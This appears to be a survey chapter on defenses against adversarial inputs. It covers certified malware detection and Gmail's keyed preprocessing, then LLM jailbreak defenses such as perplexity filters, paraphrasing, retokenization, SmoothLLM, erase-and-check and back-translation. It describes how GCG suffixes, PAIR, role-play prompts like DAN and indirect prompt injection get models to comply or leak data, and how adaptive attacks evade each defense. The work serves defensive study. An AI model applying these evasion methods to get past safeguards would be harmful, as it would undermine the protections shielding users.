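Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, adapted randomized smoothing, the method that provides certificates for images, to files. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes bytes at random from each, classifies the shortened copies and takes a vote. If it deletes each byte with probability p, then it deletes all of an attacker's r changed bytes from a given copy with probability pʳ. Such a copy contains no trace of the attack. If a share μ of the original file's copies vote "malicious", the share for the altered file is at least

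μ − 1 + pʳ

The researchers got a good balance with a deletion probability of p = 0.995, which leaves about one byte in 200. If all copies of the original file are classified as malicious and the attacker changes 128 bytes, at least 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%, of the copies are still classified as malicious, so the verdict doesn't change. The guarantee covers inserted and deleted bytes as well as replaced ones, but it ends at 139 bytes, where the bound falls below one half.

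On one collection of files, this detector was 96.5% accurate, compared with 98.9% for MalConv without deletion. For 91% of the files, its verdict was correct and certified against any 128 changes. Accuracy fell more on a second collection, from 98.9% to 86.9%, and the median certificate there was only 68 bytes. Producing a certificate takes around a thousand runs of the model per file.

The method protects the certified files against only a small class of attacks. The median certificate on the first collection was 137 bytes, about 0.06% of a file's size, while the appending attack that Lucas and colleagues tested made files up to 5% larger. Gimenez and colleagues object that any such limit is unrealistic for malware, because attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Huang and colleagues point out that a few bytes can still matter. When they ran a widely used set of handwritten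 detection rules, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

When six published attacks were run with no limit on the number of changes, four succeeded less often against random deletion than against the undefended network. The success rate of one of these four, from *Malware Makeover*, fell by 20 percentage points. Random deletion therefore gives some protection against changes the certificate doesn't cover, but doesn't guarantee it.

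### Secret preprocessing in Gmail

Google has used preprocessing to keep attackers from predicting the input to Magika, its file-type classifier. Magika examines only 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that changing 13 bytes caused Magika to misclassify files in 90% of cases without damaging them. Google had published the model it used in Gmail, so an attacker could prepare files against an exact copy.

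Replacing the production model with a private one doesn't reliably stop attacks, because an attacker can train substitute models on similar data, and attacks that fool the substitutes may also fool the private model. After simple retraining, attacks that changed 10 bytes still worked 35% of the time with a single substitute, and using more substitutes made them nearly as effective as direct attacks. Secretly changing which bytes the model used as input also failed against an attacker with enough substitutes. Training the model on attacks that changed 10 bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it on attacks that changed 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%.

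The researchers then tried scrambling the input with a secret key. Their preprocessor splits the 1,536 bytes into 16-byte blocks and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each. The model learns to classify the scrambled blocks. Full encryption uses more rounds, but adding rounds significantly reduced accuracy, while a single round had little effect. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

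This departs from the usual design, in which g(x) stays close to x and the classifier doesn't change. The preprocessor makes the effect of the attacker's changes hard to predict without the key but doesn't remove the changes, so it works only against attacks carried over from other models. The fall from 90% to 20% exaggerates the benefit, because the first attacker had the exact model and the second had only substitutes.

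An attacker could still succeed by obtaining the key and the model, or by sending enough test files to the deployed system. The researchers wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's malware detection, and did not try to prevent every attack of this kind.

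## The first preprocessing defenses against adversarial suffixes, 2023

Gradient methods that fooled image classifiers by slightly changing pixels didn't carry over easily to language models, because an attacker who changes a prompt has to swap whole tokens. Early search programs mostly failed against models trained to refuse, and people wrote jailbreaks by hand. Automated search began to work in July 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, a method of searching for adversarial suffixes, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. By September, two groups had tried to filter out the suffixes or rewrite the prompts that contained them.

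### What the suffixes could do

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request, because a model that has begun to agree usually continues. With a suffix tailored to each request, the attack succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and on 56 of 100 to Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single suffix optimized on 25 requests at once was then tested on 100 new requests, and it succeeded 98% of the time with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. The best earlier search method reached 35% with Llama 2.

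Suffixes that Zou and colleagues found on open models also worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters they couldn't see. They tried several suffixes on each request and counted it as a success if any of them worked. By this measure, the success rate rose from 1.8% with no attack to 86.6% for GPT-3.5, from 8.0% to 46.9% for GPT-4, and from zero to 66.0% for Google's PaLM-2, but it reached only 2.1% for Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT models were vulnerable partly because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a good stand-in for them.

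They also doubted that an input filter would help. Claude's chat website appeared to check prompts before the model received them, but rewording a prompt seemed to get past the check. They noted that detectors of manipulated images had all failed because attackers could target the detector and the classifier together.

### Filtering by perplexity

Jain and colleagues tested whether this was also true of text. Their simplest defense was a perplexity filter. Because perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a prompt, it can hide a short odd passage. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the model gives 90 of them a probability of 1/20 and the other 10, a short suffix, a probability of 1/10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

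exp( (90 · ln 20 + 10 · ln 10,000) / 100 ) ≈ 37

which is unremarkable. If the filter instead examines ten tokens at a time, the window that covers the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. An attacker could therefore get a suffix past a whole-prompt filter by surrounding it with enough ordinary text, but this wouldn't help against a windowed one.

The researchers tested a whole-prompt version of the filter and a windowed one. They set each threshold at the highest value found in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so those requests always passed and were left to the model's refusal training. With suffixes added, both versions stopped every prompt on four of the five models tested. On the fifth, ChatGLM-6B, 1% of prompts got past the whole-prompt version and none got past the windowed one.

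On average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The rates varied because each model computed its own perplexities. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% with ChatGLM and 16.2% with Guanaco-7B. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a service that rejects every flagged prompt.

The researchers then tested an adaptive attack, in which the search optimized for low perplexity as well as the model's compliance. Nearly all the resulting suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. When the researchers gave more weight to low perplexity, the suffixes no longer made the model comply.

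Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to 10 raised the share that worked on the model from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. The paper doesn't report how many did both. If the two outcomes were independent, about 17% of the 10-token suffixes would have done both, three times the share for 20 tokens. Using shorter suffixes therefore recovered some of the attack's strength, though the filter still stopped most attempts.

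### Adding prompt length

Much of the false-alarm problem comes from short prompts. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, to compute the perplexity of about 175,000 harmless prompts and 1,407 prompts with GCG suffixes. Some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. High values occurred with single words and short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Suffix attacks are longer because they attach a long string to a complete request.

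They therefore trained a classifier, built from decision trees, on two features, perplexity and length. They scored it by

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

where R is the share of attacks caught and P is the share of alarms that are real. The formula gives more weight to R, since they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. Leaving aside jailbreaks written by people, the classifier scored 99.1%, compared with 91.6% for the best simple threshold, a perplexity of 1,000.

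The classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffix prompts in the test set. Its catch rate and F₂ scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. That rate is far lower than the 6% to 9% that Jain and colleagues reported, but the two groups used different harmless prompts. Two-thirds of the harmless prompts in Alon and Kamfonas's collection came from a single set of instructions, and only about 7,000 came from people's conversations with GPT-4. A chatbot that receives many short messages or a lot of code would probably see more false alarms.

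The test was also static and used GCG with its default settings. An attacker who knew about the classifier could try to change both features. The classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

A later paper, *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, extends the idea of a window by trying to identify individual adversarial tokens.

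### Paraphrasing and the model's own refusals

Jain and colleagues also tried having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt and giving the target model only the paraphrase. The paraphrase should keep the meaning of the request but drop the suffix, which is mostly meaningless.

The table shows how often four small models complied with harmful requests in the researchers' tests of paraphrasing and retokenization. The researchers counted an answer as compliance if it contained none of 29 listed phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". This measure is crude, because a useless answer without any of the phrases counts as compliance, and a harmful answer that includes the word "illegal" counts as a refusal.

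| Model | Plain request | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased | With suffix, retokenized | Plain request, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | not tested | 78% | 73% |

On Vicuna, the suffix raised the attack success rate by 74 percentage points, and paraphrasing removed the whole increase. On Guanaco, paraphrasing removed 63 of the 65 points the suffix had added. Alpaca complied with nearly every harmful request even without the suffix, so there was almost no increase for paraphrasing to remove.

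Paraphrasing may have removed the suffixes equally well for all three models, but it can only restore refusals the model would have given without the suffix. Similarly, a malware normalizer helps only if the scanner recognizes the plain sample. If the scanner misses it, the antivirus company can add a signature, whereas a model's developer has to improve its refusal training.

Alpaca's attack success rate fell slightly below its rate for plain requests, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and Alpaca received the refusal instead. Jain and colleagues describe this as a possible second benefit, since an attack must also get past the paraphraser's refusal training. But the benefit comes from using a paraphraser that refuses more readily than the target, and a company with such a model might prefer to have it answer the user directly.

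Paraphrasing also made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges how often the tested model's answers beat a reference model's, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Occasionally ChatGPT answered a harmless question instead of rephrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Paraphrases were also limited to 100 tokens, which is too short to preserve a long, detailed prompt. The researchers expected larger losses on prompts that teach the model a task through examples.

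"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" showed in a white-box test that an attacker could get a suffix through a paraphraser. The test used an open model in place of ChatGPT and found an input that the model rewrote as a harmful request followed by exactly the intended suffix. This was a single demonstration, without a success rate, and the search required the paraphraser's parameters. It shows that paraphrasing doesn't stop all suffix attacks by a white-box attacker. The attack would be harder for someone who can only send prompts to the system, but the paper didn't measure how much harder.

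### Splitting the text differently

Retokenization is a milder change that leaves the text itself alone. Many tokenizers start with single characters and repeatedly merge adjacent pieces that often appear together. Jain and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which skips some merges at random, so the model receives the text in smaller pieces. They hoped that a suffix would depend on particular tokens and stop working when those tokens were split.

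Skipping 40% of merges worked best. It lowered the success rate of suffix attacks from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from about 96% to 52% on Guanaco. Falcon complied slightly more often than before, although the suffix alone hadn't increased its compliance.

Retokenization also weakened some refusals. When the researchers retokenized plain harmful requests in this test, Vicuna's compliance rose from 6% to 11%, and Guanaco's from 31% to 33%. They suggested that refusal training works well on normally split text but less well on other splits. Retokenization is in this sense the opposite of normalization, because it moves the prompt away from a standard form, the ordinary split.

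Response quality also fell, with the AlpacaEval win rate dropping from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. The extra tokens leave less room for the prompt in the context window.

An adaptive attack, which used a suffix made of pieces too small to split further, succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna and 50% on Guanaco, no better than the original attack. But the search for that suffix did not include retokenization. The attacks that defeated random image transformations averaged over many random versions at each step, which this attack did not do. The result is therefore weak evidence that retokenization would withstand a well-designed attack.

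Later work confirms that how text is split into tokens affects refusals. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) studied attacks that leave the text unchanged and search for a split that the model won't refuse. They used probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal values. Under attack, a probe for refusal became less accurate, while a probe for the text's topic did no worse than under random splitting. The model could still represent the topic, but the internal signal that normally leads to refusal was weaker, and adding that signal back restored the refusals.

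The researchers then tried training models to respond to retokenized prompts as they do to normal ones, which is close to what Jain and colleagues had suggested in 2023. The researchers proved that retokenizing only the prompts leaves the best possible model unchanged, because the text, and therefore the right answer, stays the same. If developers also retokenize the answers, the model learns to write text split into unusual tokens.

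Across three model families, this training made refusals more robust to hostile splits, with some loss of accuracy on standard tests. The training data had to include harmful prompts. On OLMo-2-7B, training on harmless prompts alone lowered the attack's success rate only from 40.0% to 31.5%. Protection against adversarial suffixes was less consistent, and only one form of the training protected all three models against them.

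*In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (2026) does not test retokenization on closed models because the defense requires access to the tokenizer. Users of a closed chatbot send text, and the company's software splits it into tokens. The company could retokenize prompts itself, but outside researchers can't easily measure the effect.

### Whether text would stay different from images

The windowed filter did better against an adaptive attack than most image filters had. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of searching through text. An image attack can adjust thousands of values a little at a time, so it can usually fool both the filter and the classifier. A 20-token suffix gives the search much less freedom. Making the suffix longer doesn't necessarily help, because the number of possible strings grows while the attacker can still try only a fixed number of them.

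They therefore proposed limiting attackers by computing power instead of by the size of the change, since nobody checks prompts by eye. To support relying on secret parameters, they cited Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, which get much of their security from keeping their models private.

Estimates of how much computation an attack needs can go out of date quickly, as they did for the random image transformations of Xie and colleagues. The evidence from 2023 shows that GCG with modest changes couldn't reliably find suffixes that both passed a windowed filter and jailbroke the language model, but it doesn't rule out another search that could do so with a practical amount of computation.

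Jain and colleagues left this question open. They wrote that if someone developed a much better search program for text, the security of language models would again be more like that of computer vision. They also asked whether adaptive attacks prepared on substitute models would work against a secret target, and whether anyone could prove a minimum amount of computation for an attack. Such a proof would give defenders a certificate based on the computation an attack requires, whereas the certificates for images and files are based on a limit on the size of the change.

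*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) adopts part of this approach, limiting attackers by both total computation and the fluency of their text. It measures fluency from short sequences of words, since perplexities from different language models aren't directly comparable.

### Measurements on newer models

Tests since 2025 have mostly used models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. They still show how the 2023 defenses work on models with better refusal training than Vicuna's.

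Windowed filters remain effective against suffixes. *LatentBreak* (2025) tested a filter with a ten-token window on 13 models, and it reduced the success rates of GCG and three other automated attacks to nearly zero.

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) filtered prompts by the perplexity of the whole prompt, which blocked attacks less completely. It pooled prompts from several attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and discarded the 10% or 20% with the highest perplexity. The 20% cut left 213 GCG prompts, about half as many as the 10% cut, but 61 of them were successful jailbreaks. It removed only two of the 1,040 AutoDAN prompts that had passed the 10% cut. In the *LatentBreak* test, the windowed filter stopped AutoDAN almost completely. The difference may come from the window, which can expose a few odd words in an otherwise readable prompt.

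Google DeepMind tested paraphrasing and perplexity filtering against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for a user. The defenses work the same way as they do against jailbreaks, although here the user is the victim rather than the attacker. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports how often hidden text in an email or calendar event made Gemini send a fictional user's passport number to the attacker. For the static tests, each cell in the table gives the success rate without a defense and then with paraphrasing. The last column gives the rate when the attack search ran against the paraphrased system.

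| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search, which adds a string of odd tokens | 84.4% → 0% | 99.4% → 0.8% | 98.6% → 17.6% | 4.8% |
| Actor Critic, in readable language | 97.6% → 1% | 98.2% → 0% | 96.8% → 53.0% | 31.2% |
| TAP, in readable language | 82.4% → 40% | 87.8% → 36.4% | 100% → 77.4% | 95.2% |

Paraphrasing was most effective against odd-looking strings, as in 2023. It was much less effective against TAP, whose instructions can keep their meaning when reworded. It also did worse on Gemini 2.0 than on 1.5, though the tests used emails for the older models and calendar events for the newer one.

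Two adaptive rates are lower than the static ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defense gave the search poor feedback, much as hidden gradients did with images. An attacker could use the static text in those cases, so the higher of the static and adaptive rates is the better estimate of the risk.

Paraphrasing didn't reduce the quality of Gemini 1.5's email summaries, although Jain and colleagues had measured losses from it. But summaries discard detail, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their data might not capture damage to complicated prompts. Paraphrasing also adds a delay, because the model can't start until the paraphrase is ready. A filter can run alongside the model and discard the answer if necessary.

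The perplexity filter's results depend on whether the test counts every attack text or only the most successful one. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless emails, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search texts on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on 1.5 Pro, but none of the readable attack texts. For Gemini 2.0, the researchers reported only the most successful text from each attack, and Beam Search's best text still worked 97.8% of the time. A filter that catches most attack texts helps little if the attacker can generate several and reuse one that passes.

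In a November 2026 test, Niloy and Rahaman (*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*) tried paraphrasing as a defense against roleplay and encoded requests. They used 20 prompts per model and had each model paraphrase its own input. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The rise amounts to two prompts, so it could easily be chance.

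The fall on Llama is also uncertain. Like Jain and colleagues, the researchers identified refusals from a list of phrases, and their list didn't match phrases written with curly apostrophes. In their larger test without defenses, this made at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals count as successful attacks. Some of the 45% may therefore have been refusals from the start, which would make paraphrasing look more effective than it was.

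## Random changes, erasure and back-translation, 2023–2024

Jain and colleagues' paraphrasing defense relied on a single rewrite of each prompt. In September and October 2023, two other groups proposed testing many altered versions of each prompt, and both calculated certificates for their defenses. Randomized smoothing had done this for images by adding noise to many copies of each one. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of noise doesn't work on text, which consists of separate symbols. Defenders have to replace characters, delete tokens or reword sentences instead.

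### Voting over altered copies

In *SmoothLLM* (2023), Robey, Wong and colleagues start from the observation that GCG suffixes are fragile. Randomly altering 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack success rate to below 1%. Their defense has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or replacing one continuous stretch.
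3. Let the model answer every copy, and have a separate judge decide which answers are harmful.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers from the winning side.

If each copy independently defuses the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of them do is

P = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, six or more are safe about 97% of the time. Robey and colleagues count a tie as safe, which raises the figure to 99%. Voting only helps if α is above one half, because it amplifies whatever a single copy usually does. With α = 0.3, the vote would succeed about 15% of the time.

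These figures are for a single attempt. The defense makes new random changes each time, so an attacker who sent the same prompt 100 times would have about a 47% chance of getting through at least once, even with ties counted as safe.

To calculate α, the researchers assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters have changed. Their average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, including a 95-character suffix. Replacing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. For k = 8, their formula gives an α of about 0.78.

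The certificate therefore covers only k-unstable suffixes. An image certificate holds for every change up to a stated size, but this one depends on how fragile the attack is, which a defender can't tell from the prompt. The proof doesn't rule out an attacker finding a less fragile suffix. The certificate also doesn't cover fluent jailbreaks, since a few misspellings rarely change what a story or pretext means.

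Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that even GCG suffixes don't fully meet the assumption. Their success rate on Llama 2 fell quickly as more characters changed, but not to zero. For scattered replacements, the fitted curve was

success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives about 4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. They propose a weaker certificate that lets an attack survive k changes with a small probability ε. This is more realistic, but the defender has to estimate ε from known attacks, and a new attack may have a higher one.

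In the original tests, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced both rates below 1%. It did less well against PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in fluent language until another complies. PAIR's success rate fell by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

SmoothLLM needs N answers for every prompt, one for each altered copy. Robey and colleagues compare this with the roughly 256,000 queries that GCG makes to find one suffix, and conclude that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker. But an attacker can reuse a suffix, and the defender has to run SmoothLLM on every prompt, including harmless ones. With N = 10, the defender makes nine extra queries per prompt, which add up to more than 256,000 after fewer than 30,000 prompts.

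Random characters also make harmless prompts harder to understand. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. With larger changes, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted this reply as a jailbreak.

### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

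Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, works even if the suffix isn't fragile. The defense runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last one, two, three, and up to d tokens erased, and it blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. Suppose a school's filter recognizes "list the quiz answers" as forbidden, and a pupil adds three odd tokens to the end to get the request past it. Erasing those three tokens restores the original request, which the filter flags.

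This works for every suffix of up to d tokens, however the attacker found it. For a collection of harmful requests P and any such suffix s,

share of P + s that erase-and-check flags ≥ share of P that the filter flags

The guarantee depends on how well the filter detects plain harmful requests, because that is what remains once the suffix is erased. The certified detection rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained on labeled examples. The DistilBERT test was so small that a filter that misses 2% of requests would still have about a 9% chance of catching all 120. An attacker can also choose or reword a request so that the filter misses it even without a suffix, and the guarantee then offers no protection.

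The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. In the table, n is the length of the full prompt, and the last column is for n = 100 and d = 20.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | about n · d | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | about nᵈ | more than 10²⁰ |

With DistilBERT, checking a prompt for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six, so in practice that certificate covers only a few tokens.

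Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and the checks were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real rate is lower because the versions of a prompt are similar. Kumar and colleagues measured about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, using harmless prompts written by ChatGPT. Erasing the end of a harmless prompt can also make it look harmful, as with "Which mushrooms can kill a dog, so that I can clear them from my garden?"

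A faster variant checks a random 30% of the versions. It caught more than 90% of prompts with 20-token GCG suffixes in under 0.03 seconds, but it has no certificate. Only one version has exactly those 20 tokens removed, and the variant checks it only 30% of the time, so removing part of a suffix must usually be enough for the filter to catch the prompt. However, the GCG search had targeted the filter without erasing.

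The full method's certificate doesn't cover suffixes longer than d or any change to the request itself, such as rewording or encoding it. The defense could in principle erase a role-play introduction added before a plainly worded request, but such introductions can be hundreds of tokens long, which would require far too many checks.

### Voting over rewrites

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou et al., 2024) keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces its random character changes with rewrites that should preserve the meaning. A language model corrects the prompt's spelling, puts its verbs in the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates it into French, summarizes it, paraphrases it or reformats it. A small neural network chooses the rewrites for each prompt. It learned to choose summaries more often for jailbreaks, since a summary may leave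 out the pretext, and lighter edits more often for harmless prompts.

The table gives their results on Vicuna-13B. The first three columns are attack success rates, and the last two measure how well the model followed instructions and how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's.

| Defense | GCG, static | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive | Instructions followed | Answers preferred |
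|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 0% | 48% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 28% | 60% | 22.9% | 62.8% |
| One paraphrase | 20% | 70% | 60% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
| Semantic smoothing, summaries only | 4% | 38% | 46% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned choice | 2% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

Using summaries alone stopped nearly as many attacks as the learned choice, so choosing mainly improved answer quality. That benefit was smaller on Llama 2, where the share of instructions followed still fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. Erase-and-check reduced answer quality much more here than Kumar and colleagues' false alarm rates suggest, probably because these harmless prompts were more varied.

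Semantic smoothing has no certificate, and it is slow because a model has to rewrite each copy of the prompt before answering it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar defense that adds random changes before rewriting. Each prompt took 7.7 seconds with ten copies and 1.6 with two, compared with 0.7 without a defense.

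When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, the suffix disappeared in only 17, although Jain and colleagues had expected a paraphrase to drop it as meaningless. In the other 83, the suffix became a readable instruction, such as to answer as computer code or in a cheerful tone. People who saw one of the model's answers and two of these paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some suffixes may therefore work partly through a meaning that people can't see, and a faithful paraphrase could turn them into fluent jailbreaks.

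### Inferring the request from the answer

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) lets the target model answer first. If it doesn't refuse, another language model reads only the answer and guesses what the user asked for, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several. The target model then receives the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

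Back-translation is input preprocessing only in a loose sense, because it works from the model's output. But it still produces a plain version of the request, much as an emulator reveals a packed program by running it. The attacker doesn't write that version and can influence it only through the model's answer.

A bad guess could make the model refuse a harmless prompt. To prevent this, the defense measures the perplexity of the start of the answer, given the guessed request. If the perplexity is above about 7.4, the guess doesn't explain the answer well, and the defense ignores the guess. This check raised Vicuna's answer quality from 6.11 to 6.34 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.80 without a defense. The defense lowered GPT-3.5's score much less, from 8.71 to 8.60, while SmoothLLM lowered it to 7.35.

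On harmless prompts, the average time per answer rose from 42 to 87 seconds, while SmoothLLM took 128 seconds. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, enough to recognize a refusal, reduced the time to 50 seconds and lowered the detection rate for GCG prompts only from 98% to 96%.

Back-translation has no certificate either. It works only if the model refuses the plain request. The researchers warn that it may fail on ciphers, because the guessing model also has to understand the answer.

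### Attacks on the defended system

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with an adaptive version of GCG. Because the random character changes have no gradient, the researchers attacked a substitute that made similar changes to tokens, then used the resulting suffixes on the real defense. These worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. As with image defenses, this may mean only that the adaptive attack was weak.

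PAIR needs no gradient, so it can run directly against a defended model. The table shows PAIR's success rate in Wang and colleagues' tests, first with prompts made for the undefended model and then with prompts made against each defense.

| Defense | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 92% |
| SmoothLLM | 30% → 72% | 2% → 18% | 24% → 98% |
| One paraphrase | 22% → 36% | 10% → 46% | 20% → 96% |
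| Back-translation | 12% → 24% | 2% → 6% | 6% → 44% |

SmoothLLM stopped protecting Vicuna once PAIR could test prompts against the defense. PAIR ran 20 conversations of three rounds for each request, so it had many chances to get past the random changes. Back-translation resisted attacks best, but the judge was lenient, counting an attack as successful only when it rated the answer 10 on a harm scale of 1 to 10.

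SmoothLLM's adaptive rate of 98% on Vicuna is about twice the 48% that Ji and colleagues reported. Lin and colleagues got 60% on a smaller Vicuna model. Different attack settings and judges probably explain much of the difference. Each of the three groups was also proposing a rival defense, and found that its own offered the best balance of safety and usefulness.

In Lin and colleagues' adaptive test, erase-and-check held PAIR's success rate to 2–12% on four models, better than SmoothLLM or semantic smoothing did. But it cut the share of instructions that Vicuna followed from 38.1% to 19.3%. Lin and colleagues' own defense held PAIR to 2–22% and lowered that share only to 36.7%. Its guarantee assumes that the chance of refusal rises at least in proportion to the amount of random change, and this may not hold for a new attack.

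Other attacks got past SmoothLLM more often. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues included examples of compliance in the prompt and succeeded more than 80% of the time on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, even with SmoothLLM, perplexity detection or both. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a success rate of 92% with no defense and between 96% and 100% with SmoothLLM. It suggests that SmoothLLM may weaken the model's refusals because the misspellings it introduces make prompts unlike the text in refusal training.

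Pratap and colleagues offer the same explanation for one of their results with fluent jailbreaks, in which SmoothLLM raised the success rate on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, from 24% to 38%. A difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but it was the largest increase among 30 comparisons. Chance probably played a part, because the measured success rate on DeepSeek-R1 also rose, from 0% to 11%, with erase-and-check, a defense that can only block prompts.

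In the same audit, erase-and-check had an average success rate of 13.16% whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. This fits the limits of its certificate, since these jailbreaks had no separate ending to remove. But Pratap and colleagues count 91 successful jailbreaks in which every erased version was unsafe. The published procedure blocks a prompt if the filter flags any version, so they may have tested a different procedure.

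## Fluent jailbreaks that pass the filters, 2023–2026

Most of the defenses from 2023 remove or disrupt features that fluent jailbreaks don't contain, so plain wording was an obvious way around them. It is less clear whether filters drove attackers to fluent prompts, because many attackers had used such prompts from the start.

### Role-play before suffixes

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The people sharing them had labeled 1,405 as jailbreaks. The earliest large family, which has ChatGPT play a character called DAN ("do anything now"), first appears in the collection on January 8, 2023. GCG came out that July, and the first defenses against suffixes had appeared by September.

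The collection has 11 families with at least nine similar prompts each, and all of them work through wording, using characters, fictional worlds, supposed developer modes or claims that the usual rules don't apply. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. Most of the people who shared jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs, since 79% of the 803 accounts did so only once.

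These prompts are hard to separate from harmless ones. Shen and colleagues mapped all the prompts by meaning and found most jailbreaks close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, in which users also ask the model to play a character.

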